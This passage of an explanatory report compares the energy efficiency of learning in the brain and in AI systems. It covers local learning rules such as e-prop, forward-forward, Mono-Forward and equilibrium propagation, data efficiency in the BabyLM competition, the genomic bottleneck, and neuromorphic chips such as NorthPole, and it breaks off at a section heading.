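- e<sub>ji</sub><sup>t+1</sup> = ψ<sub>j</sub><sup>t+1</sup>z̄<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup>

Here z<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup> is 1 if neuron i spikes at time t and 0 otherwise, so z̄<sub>i</sub> is a count of its recent spikes that fades at a rate set by α. The factor ψ<sub>j</sub> is largest when neuron j is close to its threshold, when a small change in the weight could determine whether it spikes.

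The learning signal L<sub>j</sub> is the current output error, sent to neuron j through weights that can be random, as in feedback alignment. The synapse changes by −ηL<sub>j</sub>e<sub>ji</sub> at each step. The gradient formula is exact only if L<sub>j</sub> includes every later effect of neuron j's spikes. In practice, e-prop leaves out the effects that pass through other neurons, because they are not yet known.

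A trace can connect events separated by a second or more if the neuron itself changes slowly. Bellec and colleagues used neurons whose thresholds rise after each spike and then slowly fall back. In one task, each trial lasted 2,250 milliseconds. A simulated animal saw cues on its left and right during the first 1,050 milliseconds and had to turn toward the side with more of them. The learning signal was zero until the last 150 milliseconds, but the traces lasted long enough for the network to learn the task.

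The arithmetic for e-prop grows with the number of synapses, as it does for running the network. E-prop doesn't always use less memory than backpropagation through time. Backpropagation stores a state for every neuron at every step, while e-prop with slowly changing neurons stores a trace for every synapse, however long the sequence. If each neuron has 1,000 synapses and a step lasts a millisecond, e-prop uses less memory only for sequences longer than about a second. Training on a batch with a GPU also requires a separate set of traces for each sequence in the batch.

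Traces can also undo the saving from sparse activity. A digital chip that updated every trace each millisecond would make 1,000 updates a second at each synapse, while a synapse in the brain receives a spike only about 0.7 times a second. Chips can wait until the next spike arrives to calculate how much a simple trace has faded, but the traces of slowly changing neurons also depend on the receiving neuron's state between spikes. In a real neuron, the trace may be a concentration of calcium ions or activated enzymes, which fades without any calculation.

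Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) point out in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* that designers have optimized GPUs and other mainstream AI chips for large, dense batches of arithmetic, so sparse local updates tend to leave more of the chip idle. Part of backpropagation's advantage over local rules on current hardware therefore comes from how that hardware is designed.

### Operation counts for a noisy network

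Ikemoto counted the operations and memory used by rules that learn from forward passes alone. In a noise-modulated network, each unit draws two random numbers and outputs 1 if its input lies between them, and 0 otherwise. A single output carries little information, so the network processes each example 64 times and averages the results.

The random variation also shows how strongly the units are connected. If unit i happens to fire more often in some of the 64 runs, the input d<sub>j</sub> to a unit above it will rise in the same runs, by an amount that depends on the weight between them:

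estimated W<sub>ji</sub> = Cov(d<sub>j</sub>, z<sub>i</sub>) / Var(z<sub>i</sub>)

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the output of unit i, Cov measures how much two quantities vary together, and Var measures how much one varies. The network can send errors back through these estimates without reading its weights in transposed order. A simpler rule estimates each unit's effect on the final error directly, which takes less memory but gives less accurate updates.

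The counts below are for one update of a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, using 128 examples. A gated addition adds a weight only if a binary signal is 1, so it needs no multiplier.

| Network and rule | Full MACs (millions) | Gated additions (millions) | Extra memory (thousands of numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, backpropagation | 1.61 | 0 | 29.1 |
| Noisy network, backpropagation | 34.6 | 68.7 | 1,060 |
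| Noisy network, estimated weights | 1.06 | 104 | 17 |
| Noisy network, simpler rule | 0.52 | 71.3 | 0.6 |

In the noisy network, the rule with estimated weights needs 1/33 as many full MACs and about 1/60 as much extra memory as backpropagation. This comparison overstates the new rule's advantage, because this version of backpropagation sends a separate error back for each of the 64 runs, although the error is the same for all of them. Ikemoto notes that a better implementation of backpropagation would need fewer MACs and less memory.

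The rule with estimated weights uses 0.55 million fewer MACs than backpropagation in an ordinary network but adds 104 million gated additions. Pan and colleagues used 1.5 picojoules for a 16-bit MAC and 0.03 for an addition. At those rates, the ordinary network would use 2.4 microjoules on arithmetic and the noisy one 4.7. These figures exclude the energy for generating random numbers and moving data. Ikemoto did not measure energy and calls the result "a different trade-off rather than a demonstrated saving". The rule needs few multipliers and little memory, which could make a learning chip smaller, but it has to process every example many times. On a crossbar, reading the transposed weights already takes almost no extra energy, so the rule would save nothing on that part of the work.

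## Do local learning rules save energy at equal accuracy?

Operation counts don't include how many passes through the data a rule needs or how much power the chip draws during training. Spyra and Dzwinel (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*, measured both in almost 1,000 training runs on NVIDIA A100s. They compared three forward-only algorithms with backpropagation on four image tasks: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). When trained until it stopped improving, each forward-only algorithm used at least three times as much energy as backpropagation.

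### Forward-only training on a GPU

Forward-forward used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation and was up to 1.1 percentage points less accurate. It does only about a third more arithmetic per example, so most of the extra energy must come from longer training or poorer use of the GPU.

Cascaded Forward attaches a small classifier to each block of an image network and trains each classifier independently. It used 3.0 to 7.1 times as much energy as backpropagation. Its accuracy was within 0.4 points of backpropagation's on the two easier tasks but 18.8 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 lower on CIFAR-100.

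Mono-Forward did better. It trains one layer at a time, and each layer has its own small classifier that predicts the label from that layer's activations. The error changes only the classifier and the weights directly below it. Spyra and Dzwinel tested it once with about as many passes through the data as backpropagation had used, and once with as many as it needed to stop improving:

| Task | Backpropagation, accuracy | Mono-Forward, equal passes | Energy vs. backpropagation | Mono-Forward, trained fully | Energy vs. backpropagation |
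|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 98.0% | 0.98 | 98.4% | 3.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.4% | 88.9% | 0.96 | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 61.4% | 0.80 | 66.4% | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.9% | 32.9% | 0.88 | 37.9% | 3.8 |

Mono-Forward clearly used less energy than backpropagation at equal accuracy only on CIFAR-100, where it saved 12.5%. This saving may not carry over to other machines. Mono-Forward took as long as backpropagation and saved energy only because the GPU drew less power. The networks were so small that backpropagation kept the GPU busy 11.5% of the time on average, and Mono-Forward 6%. Spyra and Dzwinel expect the difference in power to shrink on a smaller or busier chip.

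The stopping rule also favored Mono-Forward in the equal-pass comparison. Backpropagation stopped only after 20 passes without improvement in validation loss (the error on images held back from training). On CIFAR-100 it averaged 43 passes, so it had reached its best loss about 20 passes before it stopped. Mono-Forward's budget was based on all 43 passes, and none of its passes were used to confirm that improvement had stopped. Stopping backpropagation at its best point would have saved about 47% of its energy, though its accuracy might have changed slightly.

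When trained fully, Mono-Forward needed 3.5 to 4.5 times as many passes as backpropagation. The total energy depends on both factors:

relative energy = relative energy per pass × relative number of passes

Suppose backpropagation needs 50 passes at 100 joules each, or 5,000 joules, while a local rule needs 200 passes at 80 joules each, or 16,000 joules. The local rule would save energy only if it finished within 62 passes. Since no learning rule can cut the arithmetic per example more than threefold, a rule that needs over three times as many passes as backpropagation does more arithmetic in total.

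With its extra passes, Mono-Forward was also more accurate than backpropagation on the CIFAR tasks. Spyra and Dzwinel tested whether the additional classifiers explained this by attaching them to an ordinary network and letting the errors travel through all its layers as usual. This control was less accurate than plain backpropagation, by 1.65 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.06 points on CIFAR-100, so the classifiers alone don't explain the gain. Blocking the errors between layers and training one layer at a time, with many more passes, raised accuracy by 4.1 and 3.2 points over a similar network trained jointly. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't separate their effects. Spyra and Dzwinel suggest that training layers separately limits what each can memorize.

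All of these CIFAR networks were weak. A small convolutional network trained with backpropagation in the same study reached 85.6% on CIFAR-10.

### The estimate for binary forward-forward

Jaiswal and colleagues project that their binary version of forward-forward would cut energy use by 10 to 100 times. They trained the networks in software on GPUs and used operation counts to estimate the energy for a chip that nobody has built. The chip would use p-bits, devices whose unstable magnets produce random zeros and ones with very little energy.

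One version, which also used binary values in part of the learning rule, scored 53.5% on CIFAR-10 with one p-bit per unit and 72.4% with seven. Ordinary forward-forward scores close to the higher figure, at about 73%, but the most heavily binarized version reached only 64.3% with seven p-bits. According to the same paper, forward-forward is 10 to 20 points less accurate than backpropagation on this task, so the estimated energy saving is not at equal accuracy. The binary networks also needed about twice as many passes. The paper's counts are for a single batch, so including the extra passes would halve the saving to a factor of between 5 and 50.

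### Equilibrium propagation in deeper networks

Equilibrium propagation has come closer to backpropagation's accuracy. Earlier experiments mostly used networks with fewer than six trainable layers. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (Vinayak and Srinivasan, 2025) trained one with 13 by adding skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers. The network scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.8% for a similar network trained with backpropagation, but it was four points behind on CIFAR-100.

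Each update took 220 rounds of settling: 120 without a nudge, 50 with the output nudged toward the correct answer and 50 with it nudged away. Each round took 4 operations per weight, so an update took 880 operations per weight, compared with 6 for backpropagation. Training took more than 30 hours on one GPU. The method also used more memory, 1,612 mebibytes compared with 1,324.

In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) reduced the amount of settling needed. A predictive coding network compares each layer's activity with a prediction from the layer below and settles by reducing the differences. Without a nudge, an ordinary forward pass finds the settled state immediately, so only the nudged phases need repeated rounds of settling. The best number of rounds was about equal to the number of layers. For ten layers and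 two nudged phases, settling would take roughly 80 operations per weight, which is still 13 times backpropagation's total.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, a five-layer network had an error rate of 60.0%, compared with 59.8% for backpropagation. With full-size images and a ten-layer network, the error rates were 33.8% for the method and 32.4% for backpropagation. When the network was allowed five guesses per image instead of one, these fell to 13.2% and 12.2%.

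Equilibrium propagation also works for generating images. Gower (2026), in *PotentialEP*, used it to train a generator on CIFAR-10 and measured how closely the generated images matched the statistics of real ones. Equilibrium propagation scored 3.64 and backpropagation 3.54, where lower is better.

### The largest tasks so far

Among these results, the 32-by-32 version of ImageNet is the largest task on which a local rule has matched backpropagation. Other local rules do worse than backpropagation on full-size ImageNet. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed random matrices of direct feedback alignment with small trained networks. This raised the accuracy of a small image transformer from 0.7% to 66.3%, but backpropagation reached 73.6%. They also estimated that running all the layers of another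 image network in parallel would make its backward step 4.4 times faster. Running layers in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total work, so the speedup doesn't imply an energy saving.

Al Mubasher and Awad list the best forward-forward accuracy on ImageNet as 26.2%, compared with 76.2% for a standard network trained with backpropagation. The Weight Mirror method comes within 0.1 points of backpropagation on one ImageNet network, but it still sends errors back through every layer, so it avoids none of the arithmetic that step requires.

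For language models, the results closest to backpropagation's come from a method that still partly uses it. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split 24-layer transformers into two or four modules and stopped error signals from passing between modules, while backpropagation still trained the layers inside each one. Every module learned to predict the next token, using a copy of the final module's output weights. With two modules, a model with 2 billion weights averaged 45.8% on six tests, compared with 46.1% for backpropagation through the whole model. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 3.1% higher with two modules and 6.1% higher with four.

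Smaller modules also did worse in earlier experiments that *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reviews. A six-layer transformer had a validation loss of 3.62 with backpropagation, 3.65 when split into two blocks and 3.80 when each layer learned separately.

Whether the compromise saves energy depends on how the GPUs divide the work. The extra parts in the two-module models added 11 to 13% to the arithmetic per token. When each GPU processed different data, the 2-billion-weight model trained at 53,000 tokens a second, compared with 62,000 for backpropagation. When each GPU held different layers, the method was up to 1.44 times as fast as backpropagation, because it freed memory for larger batches. If the GPUs drew the same power with both methods, this one would use about 17% more energy per token than backpropagation in the first arrangement and up to 31% less in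 the second.

### Unsuitable hardware or poor credit assignment

Local rules may use more energy only because GPUs are designed for dense matrix arithmetic. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) suggests that they may save energy on hardware where communication is the bottleneck. Alternatively, local rules may be worse at credit assignment (working out how much each weight contributed to an error), in which case they would learn less well on any chip.

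The hardware explanation fits equilibrium propagation, which assigns credit almost as well as backpropagation. Most of its extra work on a GPU is simulating the settling that an analog circuit would do physically. However, Kerjan and colleagues note that physical versions have worked only at very small scales, and that it is unclear whether their own network would run efficiently on such hardware. Gower adds that attention, the operation transformers use to compare tokens, is hard to build in analog circuits. Removing it made no measurable difference to a CIFAR-10 generator trained with backpropagation, but today's language models rely on it heavily.

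A more efficient chip wouldn't fix forward-forward's low accuracy, because it would still run the same learning rule. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) propose two causes in *The Price of Locality*. When all the layers learn at once, each layer's update changes the input to the layer above, which has to keep adjusting. The layers' responses to different images also become more alike with depth, so the upper layers have less information for telling the images apart. Their proof of the first effect gives only an upper limit on the resulting error and applies near the network's starting weights, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is in a fully trained network.

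Mono-Forward finishes training each layer before starting the next, so each layer's input stays fixed while it trains, but this takes many more passes. Training layers separately can also leave errors in the lower ones. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* cites a proof that, for certain kinds of function, lower layers can correct their errors only by training together with higher ones.

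### What it costs the brain to change a synapse

The brain's own learning also uses energy. In *A Cost of Long-Term Memory in Drosophila* (2005), Mery and Kawecki trained fruit flies and then deprived them of food and water. Flies that had formed long-term memories died about 20% sooner than controls. Flies that had formed a less stable kind of memory, which doesn't require making new proteins, did not die detectably sooner. Plaçais and colleagues later found that flies roughly doubled their sugar consumption while forming long-term memories.

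*Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation* (Girard, Jiang and van Rossum, 2023) puts the energy needed to form long-term memories at about 10 millijoules per bit. An A100 GPU uses several hundred million times less energy to fetch a bit from main memory, though fetching a bit is a different job from storing one for days. The estimate is indirect, but it suggests that lasting synaptic changes take a lot of energy even though the brain's learning rules are probably local.

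Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, modeled the energy of learning as the sum of all the changes to all the synapses:

M = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> |w<sub>i</sub>(t + 1) − w<sub>i</sub>(t)|

Here w<sub>i</sub>(t) is the strength of synapse i after t updates. The vertical bars mean that increases and decreases both use energy, even if they later cancel out. A synapse that makes 55 increases and 45 decreases of one unit each ends up only 10 units stronger but uses the energy for 100 units of change. If the directions were random, 10,000 updates would typically leave it about 100 units from where it started, so about 99% of the energy would be wasted.

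Their solution, synaptic caching, first records changes in a temporary form that uses little energy. The synapse makes a change permanent only when the accumulated total passes a threshold, by which time many increases and decreases have canceled. In the example, waiting until the end would reduce the energy used for permanent changes from 100 units to 10, though maintaining the temporary changes would also use some energy. Caching also works with backpropagation, so the saving doesn't depend on using a local rule. GPUs already do something similar when they train in batches, adding up the changes from many examples before updating each weight.

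## How much is due to learning from less data?

A recent language model is trained on about 150,000 times as many words as a person hears and reads while growing up. The brain's energy saving in learning is a far smaller multiple, because the brain uses more energy per word than a data center does.

### Words heard and words read

Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, was trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has ever heard, according to the organizers of BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. They put Chinchilla's training data at 1.4 trillion words, but that was the number of tokens, so the true figure is closer to 1 trillion words.

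Newer models were trained on more text. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, and Alibaba 36 trillion for Qwen3 (2025). At three words to four tokens, these figures equal 11 to 27 trillion words. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish figures for their best models.

Home recordings by Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) suggest that children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 36 to 126 million by age 18. Reading for an hour a day from age 8, at 240 words a minute, adds about 53 million. The total therefore ranges from about 40 million words without reading to 180 million with it, and the models were trained on 60,000 to 750,000 times as many. The calculations below use 100 million words for a person and 15 trillion for a frontier model.

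### From words to joules

Zador and colleagues' figure of 50,000 megawatt-hours for a frontier training run works out to 12 joules per word if the model trains on 15 trillion words. A 20-watt brain uses 4.4 megawatt-hours in 25 years, or about 158 joules per word if it takes in 100 million words. The brain uses 13 times as much energy per word, and its total is lower only because it learns from far fewer words.

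The number of words is one of the three factors that multiply to give the training energy. Combining it with the earlier estimates for operations and hardware gives:

| Factor | Model / brain | Share of the gap (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 150,000 | 128% |
| Operations per word | 1/1,700 to 1/170 | −80% to −55% |
| Energy per operation | 13 to 130 | 27% to 52% |
| Training energy | about 11,000 | 100% |

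The share for words exceeds 100% because the brain does far more operations per word than the model. Most of those operations have little to do with words, because the brain also handles vision and movement. Measuring experience in a different unit would change the first two rows but not their product.

The 150,000-fold ratio doesn't show how many words a model would need to learn only what a child knows.

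### What models learn from a child's share of words

The BabyLM competition comes closer to testing this. Entrants train on at most 10 million or 100 million words and may go through them up to ten times. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading public entries in the 10-million-word track as of September 8, 2026. The top entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carried out the research by itself. In the 100-million-word track, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the best English grammar score as of May, and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the best world knowledge score as of its release in September.

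| Test | 10 million words | 100 million words | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (BLiMP) | 67 to 73% | 80.75% | 50% |
| Elementary world knowledge (EWoK) | – | 59.5% | 50% |
| Tracking objects as they move | 17 to 29% | – | 20% |
| Everyday physical knowledge | 36 to 41% | – | 37.5% |

Individual people score about 89% on BLiMP, so the best 100-million-word model is four-fifths of the way from guessing to human performance. It was trained on about as many words as a teenager has heard, so on grammar, people's advantage in learning from less data is much smaller than 150,000-fold. On world knowledge and object tracking, these models are barely better than guessing, and nobody knows how many words they would need to match people.

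Language models' test scores rise slowly with more training text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the strongest designs averaged 57.3 on the language tests after training on 10 million words and 63.0 after 100 million, though the second model was also larger.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) object in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that a child hears each sentence once, while a model may read it ten times. The organizers had argued in 2024 that people can return to their memories and learn from them again, but Bazin and colleagues reply that the organizers never justified this claim. The hippocampus replays recent experiences during sleep, which gives the claim some biological support but doesn't show that children rehearse whole sentences ten times.

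### Structure inherited through the genome

Zador argues in The Transmitter that animals need so little data because they are born with circuits shaped by evolution. The genome has to encode the instructions for those circuits, but it is much smaller than a full description of the brain, a constraint he calls the genomic bottleneck. Listing the target of every synapse would take log<sub>2</sub>(number of neurons) bits per synapse, and each letter of the genome holds 2 bits.

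| | Fruit fly | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 50 million | 100 trillion |
| Bits needed to list the targets | 860 million | 3.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Bits in the genome | 360 million | 6 billion |
| Shortfall | 2.4-fold | 600,000-fold |

The human genome can store about as much information as 375 million 16-bit weights, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. Although a fly's genome could almost hold the fly's wiring diagram, the human genome can hold only rules for growing the brain's wiring, such as which types of cell connect and how many copies of a circuit to make.

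Some inherited structure must matter for language, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to talk. But the human and chimpanzee genomes differ at only about 35 million single letters, or about 9 megabytes of information. Insertions and deletions add more, but many of the differences probably have no effect, so whatever evolved specifically for language had to be encoded in a small amount of genetic information.

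Linguists have argued over this for decades. Noam Chomsky held that children's experience fits endless possible grammars, so children must be born with constraints that rule most of them out. Language models start without such constraints and still learn most of the grammar that BLiMP tests. Much of grammar can therefore be learned from text, though children may not learn it the same way. Bazin and colleagues note that training on child-directed speech has done little to improve the models' scores, which suggests that children process this speech differently from the models.

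### Whether evolution counts as pretraining

Zador and colleagues describe the brain's starting structure as the result of "uncountable 'training' trials over evolutionary history." On this view, a newborn resembles a model that has finished pretraining. Pretrained models also learn quickly and can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt.

The best argument against comparing evolution to pretraining is that evolution can pass on only a tiny fraction of the information in a human brain's synapses, while pretraining sets every weight in a network. Evolution's role looks more like that of the engineers who choose a model's architecture and learning rule. The comparison with pretraining fits a fly's instincts fairly well but human language poorly.

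Counting evolution as part of a child's training would change the explanation for the brain's sample efficiency but not the number of words the child learns from, because the genome doesn't pass on ancestors' words. If inherited structure is responsible for the efficiency, copying the brain's learning rule into a random network would recover only part of the advantage.

Counting the energy used by past generations would also greatly change the comparison. About 117 billion people have ever been born. If they lived 30 years on average and used 100 watts each, together they used 3 trillion megawatt-hours, enough for 60 million frontier training runs. That is about 380 megawatt-hours for each of the 8 billion people alive today, compared with 22 for a single upbringing. The frontier model would then have used about 125 times as much energy as one person, instead of more than 2,000 times. This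 estimate leaves out the energy used by earlier species, and a company could likewise divide its model's training energy among the users.

BabyLM models can also inherit knowledge from models trained on far more text. *Qwenfant* (2026) reports an 11-point gain over its baseline in the multilingual track, partly from text that a large language model had condensed and translated. The small model's word count leaves out the vast amount of text used to train the large one.

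### Senses, choices and rewards

Word counts leave out experience such as the months a child spends picking things up before learning the word "heavy". If we count the data the eyes send to the brain, people learn from more data than models do. A common estimate is that each eye sends 10 million bits a second. At that rate, over 25 years of 16-hour days, two eyes would send about 1.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, 16 times as much as the text of 20 trillion tokens.

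Counting raw bytes exaggerates the difference, since one moment of vision closely resembles the next. Children born blind also learn to talk, so large amounts of visual data can't be necessary for language. Touch, hearing and other people may still provide what these children need to learn it.

Adding pictures hasn't yet helped small language models. In the 2025 competition, two baseline models trained on a mixture of plain text and captioned images averaged 54.7 and 55.8 on the language tests, while text-only baselines with the same word limit averaged 55.4 to 63.0. This is only weak evidence against the value of rich sensory input, because captions had replaced half of the ordinary text and a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for handling an object.

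Children also choose what to attend to. Researchers have tried ordering text from simple to complex, but Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Letting the model's own performance guide training works better. The 2025 winner on language tasks with 10 million words of training text averaged 58.3, one point above the best baseline. Its training concentrated on the words it predicted least accurately. But this method could only select among words in a fixed text, while a child can ask a question or drop a cup to see what happens.

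Evolution also gave the brain signals about what is worth learning. Dopamine neurons respond when a reward is better or worse than expected, and other chemicals adjust how readily synapses change. The nearest BabyLM equivalent is feedback from a larger model. Charpentier and colleagues trained a small model with a teacher that corrected its writing, and it averaged 54.1, compared with 55.4 for the same design trained on text alone. An entry that used a teacher's ratings of its stories as rewards reached 54.4. Neither kind of feedback is similar enough to hunger, pain or a parent's attention to test the effect of the brain's own signals.

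### Better training on the same text

Better learning rules are the easiest cause to test, because researchers can hold the text fixed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation. With the standard method, making more passes over the text or adding more weights eventually led to overfitting, in which the model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting new text.

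Two changes helped. Kim and colleagues strengthened weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero during training, to as much as 30 times the usual level. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. They measured the data saving as the amount of text the standard method would need to predict equally well, divided by the amount they used:

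| Method | Data saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model with 1.4 billion weights | 2.09 | measured |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 2.29 | projected |
| Ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each | 3.75 | measured |
| Ensemble of unlimited number and size | 5.17 | projected |

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further in *q0*, using 100 million tokens and a model with 1.8 billion weights. Their method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and saves a copy of the model after each cycle. Each new copy learns partly from the predictions of the one before it. The final prediction is a weighted average of the copies' predictions. After 960 passes in total, the data saving reached 12.9.

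A factor of 12.9 is 21% of the 150,000-fold difference in words on a logarithmic scale. If it held for frontier models, training methods alone would account for a substantial part of the difference. Kim and colleagues project that their own savings will persist with more data, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/12,500 of the amount assumed here for a frontier model.

### Saving data by using more energy

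Extra passes and extra models use extra energy. If the energy per operation stays the same, then:

relative training energy = (total passes × relative arithmetic per token) / data saving

The baseline is an ordinary model with the same number of weights that reads enough text once to perform equally well. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites the finding that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, so four passes cut the data needed almost fourfold for about the same energy. Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb gives about 16 passes for each of their five models, or 80 in total. The model in *q0* also runs 10 of its 30 layers five times for every token, which raises the amount of arithmetic 2.3-fold.

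| Method | Total passes | Arithmetic per token | Data saving | Relative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the text | 4 | 1 | almost 4 | about 1 |
| Ensemble of five | 80 | 1 | 3.75 | 21 |
| *q0* | 960 | 2.3 | 12.9 | about 170 |

These multiples are rough. Kim and colleagues' standard method also went through its text more than once, and if it made four passes, the ensemble used only about five times as much energy as the standard method. The figure for *q0* leaves out the energy used to compute the earlier copies' predictions.

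An ensemble also uses more energy after training, because every member has to process every token of a reply. The best 256-pass version of *q0* combined 128 copies, though far fewer gave most of the benefit. Distillation can reduce this energy use by training one small model on the ensemble's output. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models into one the size of a single member and kept 83% of the improvement.

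More computation per word can also replace some of the weights. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) built a model that passes each token through the same block of weights repeatedly, somewhat as the brain reuses its circuits through loops. Trained on about 10 million words and using 16 repetitions, it averaged 46.2 on three tests, compared with 45.1 for the best ordinary transformer. More than 16 repetitions made it slightly worse. Gülbahar and colleagues say they were not trying to save computation.

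The trade is more favorable for a model that has already learned a lot. Kim and colleagues gave a pretrained model with 3 billion weights further training on mathematics. An ensemble of four models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.4% on three tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The ensemble would have used less training energy than the single model if each member made fewer than 4.6 passes over the 4 billion tokens.

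Developers often train models on more text than they need to. For a fixed amount of training computation, the usual recommendation is about 20 tokens per weight, but Kim and colleagues note that some models now train on around 2,000. A smaller model needs more text to reach the same skill as a larger one, but then uses less energy for every reply. Part of the difference between how many words people and models learn from therefore comes from developers using plentiful text to save computation later.

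## What have neuromorphic processors shown?

A neuromorphic processor copies some of the brain's physical features in silicon, so engineers can use it to measure how much energy those features save. Intel's Loihi 2, IBM's NorthPole, and SpiNNaker2 (a joint project of universities in Dresden and Manchester) each copy a different set of features. They are often at least 70 times as energy-efficient as a GPU that processes one input at a time. When the GPU processes a large batch, the advantage falls to a few-fold or disappears.

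### How the three chips work

| Feature | Loihi 2 | NorthPole | SpiNNaker2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | Yes, and they can carry numbers | No | Yes, in software |
| Memory beside computation | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Work triggered by events | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learning on the chip | Yes, with local rules | No | Yes, in software |

Loihi 2 copies all four features. Each core keeps its neurons and synapses in its own memory and computes when spikes arrive. A spike can carry a whole number, so one spike can convey what would otherwise take several. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cores run independently within each time step and wait for one another before starting the next. A step therefore lasts only as long as the busiest core takes, which can be as little as 200 nanoseconds. A learning engine beside the synapse memory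 changes weights using a local rule.

NorthPole copies only one feature of the brain, the placement of memory next to computation. It has 256 cores, each with 0.75 megabytes of memory and a circuit for multiplying matrices. All the weights stay in that memory, and only the activations passing between chips have to leave. NorthPole runs ordinary quantized networks trained elsewhere. The Next Platform reports that NorthPole runs on a conventional clock, unlike TrueNorth, IBM's earlier spiking chip.

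SpiNNaker2 is the most flexible of the three because its neurons are implemented in software. According to *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023), it has 152 small Arm processors, each with 128 kilobytes of memory and a circuit for MACs. A processor can stay idle until an interrupt signals that new data has reached its memory. The chip also has 2 gigabytes of separate memory, which lets it hold larger models but requires some of the data movement that NorthPole avoids.

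The first SpiNNaker was built to simulate brains. *SpiNNaker 2* (2019) describes how each core simulated its neurons for a millisecond and then exchanged spikes with the others, so that the simulation kept pace with real time. *SpiNNaker2* (2024) reports that the second version can run conventional networks as well as spiking ones. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes training a spiking network on the chip with a form of backpropagation that sends errors back only for the moments when neurons spiked, so event-driven hardware doesn't require a local learning rule.

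### NorthPole and the placement of memory

NorthPole comes closest to testing a single brain feature. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) describes running a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. Each of the model's 14 layers had its own card, and the output layer used the other two. Requests from 28 users moved from card to card as on an assembly line. The cards produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or about 0.024 joules per token.

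They ran the same model on several NVIDIA GPUs. The L4 in the table below is a small one for low-power inference.

| Processor | Requests at once | Milliseconds per token for each user | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 0.99 | 42.2 | – |
| H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 0.58 | 72.7 |
| L4 | 1 | 9.26 | 1.50 | 28 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 8.8 |
| A100 | 64 | 20.1 | 7.98 | 5.3 |
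| L4 | 64 | 46.3 | 19.2 | 2.2 |

The 72.7-fold advantage is over an H100 serving one user, the setting in which a GPU responded fastest. NorthPole is only about 2.2 times as energy-efficient as an L4 GPU processing a batch of 64 requests, although each L4 user waits 47 times as long for a token as a NorthPole user. This is what we would expect if most of NorthPole's saving comes from not fetching weights, because batching saves much of the same energy.

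The GPU figures are also less certain than NorthPole's. Appuswamy and colleagues measured the power of the NorthPole cards but couldn't measure how the GPUs' power changed with batch size. They used one figure for each GPU, 700 watts for the H100, and warned that this may underestimate the GPUs' efficiency. The error is probably largest for single requests, which leave most of the GPU idle. When Abreu and colleagues ran small language models for one user, an H100 drew only about 130 watts. At that power, NorthPole's advantage would be about 13-fold instead of 73-fold. The true advantage is probably in between, since the model in the NorthPole comparison was eight times larger and would have kept the GPU's memory busier.

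Two other differences partly offset each other. NorthPole used 4-bit activations while the GPUs used 16-bit ones, though both used 4-bit weights. But the H100 was made with a much newer process (4 nanometers, compared with NorthPole's 12). Appuswamy and colleagues credit the result mainly to the bandwidth of on-chip memory and secondarily to the lower precision. NorthPole has no spikes and doesn't rely on sparse activity, so neither can explain its advantage.

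### A larger NorthPole system

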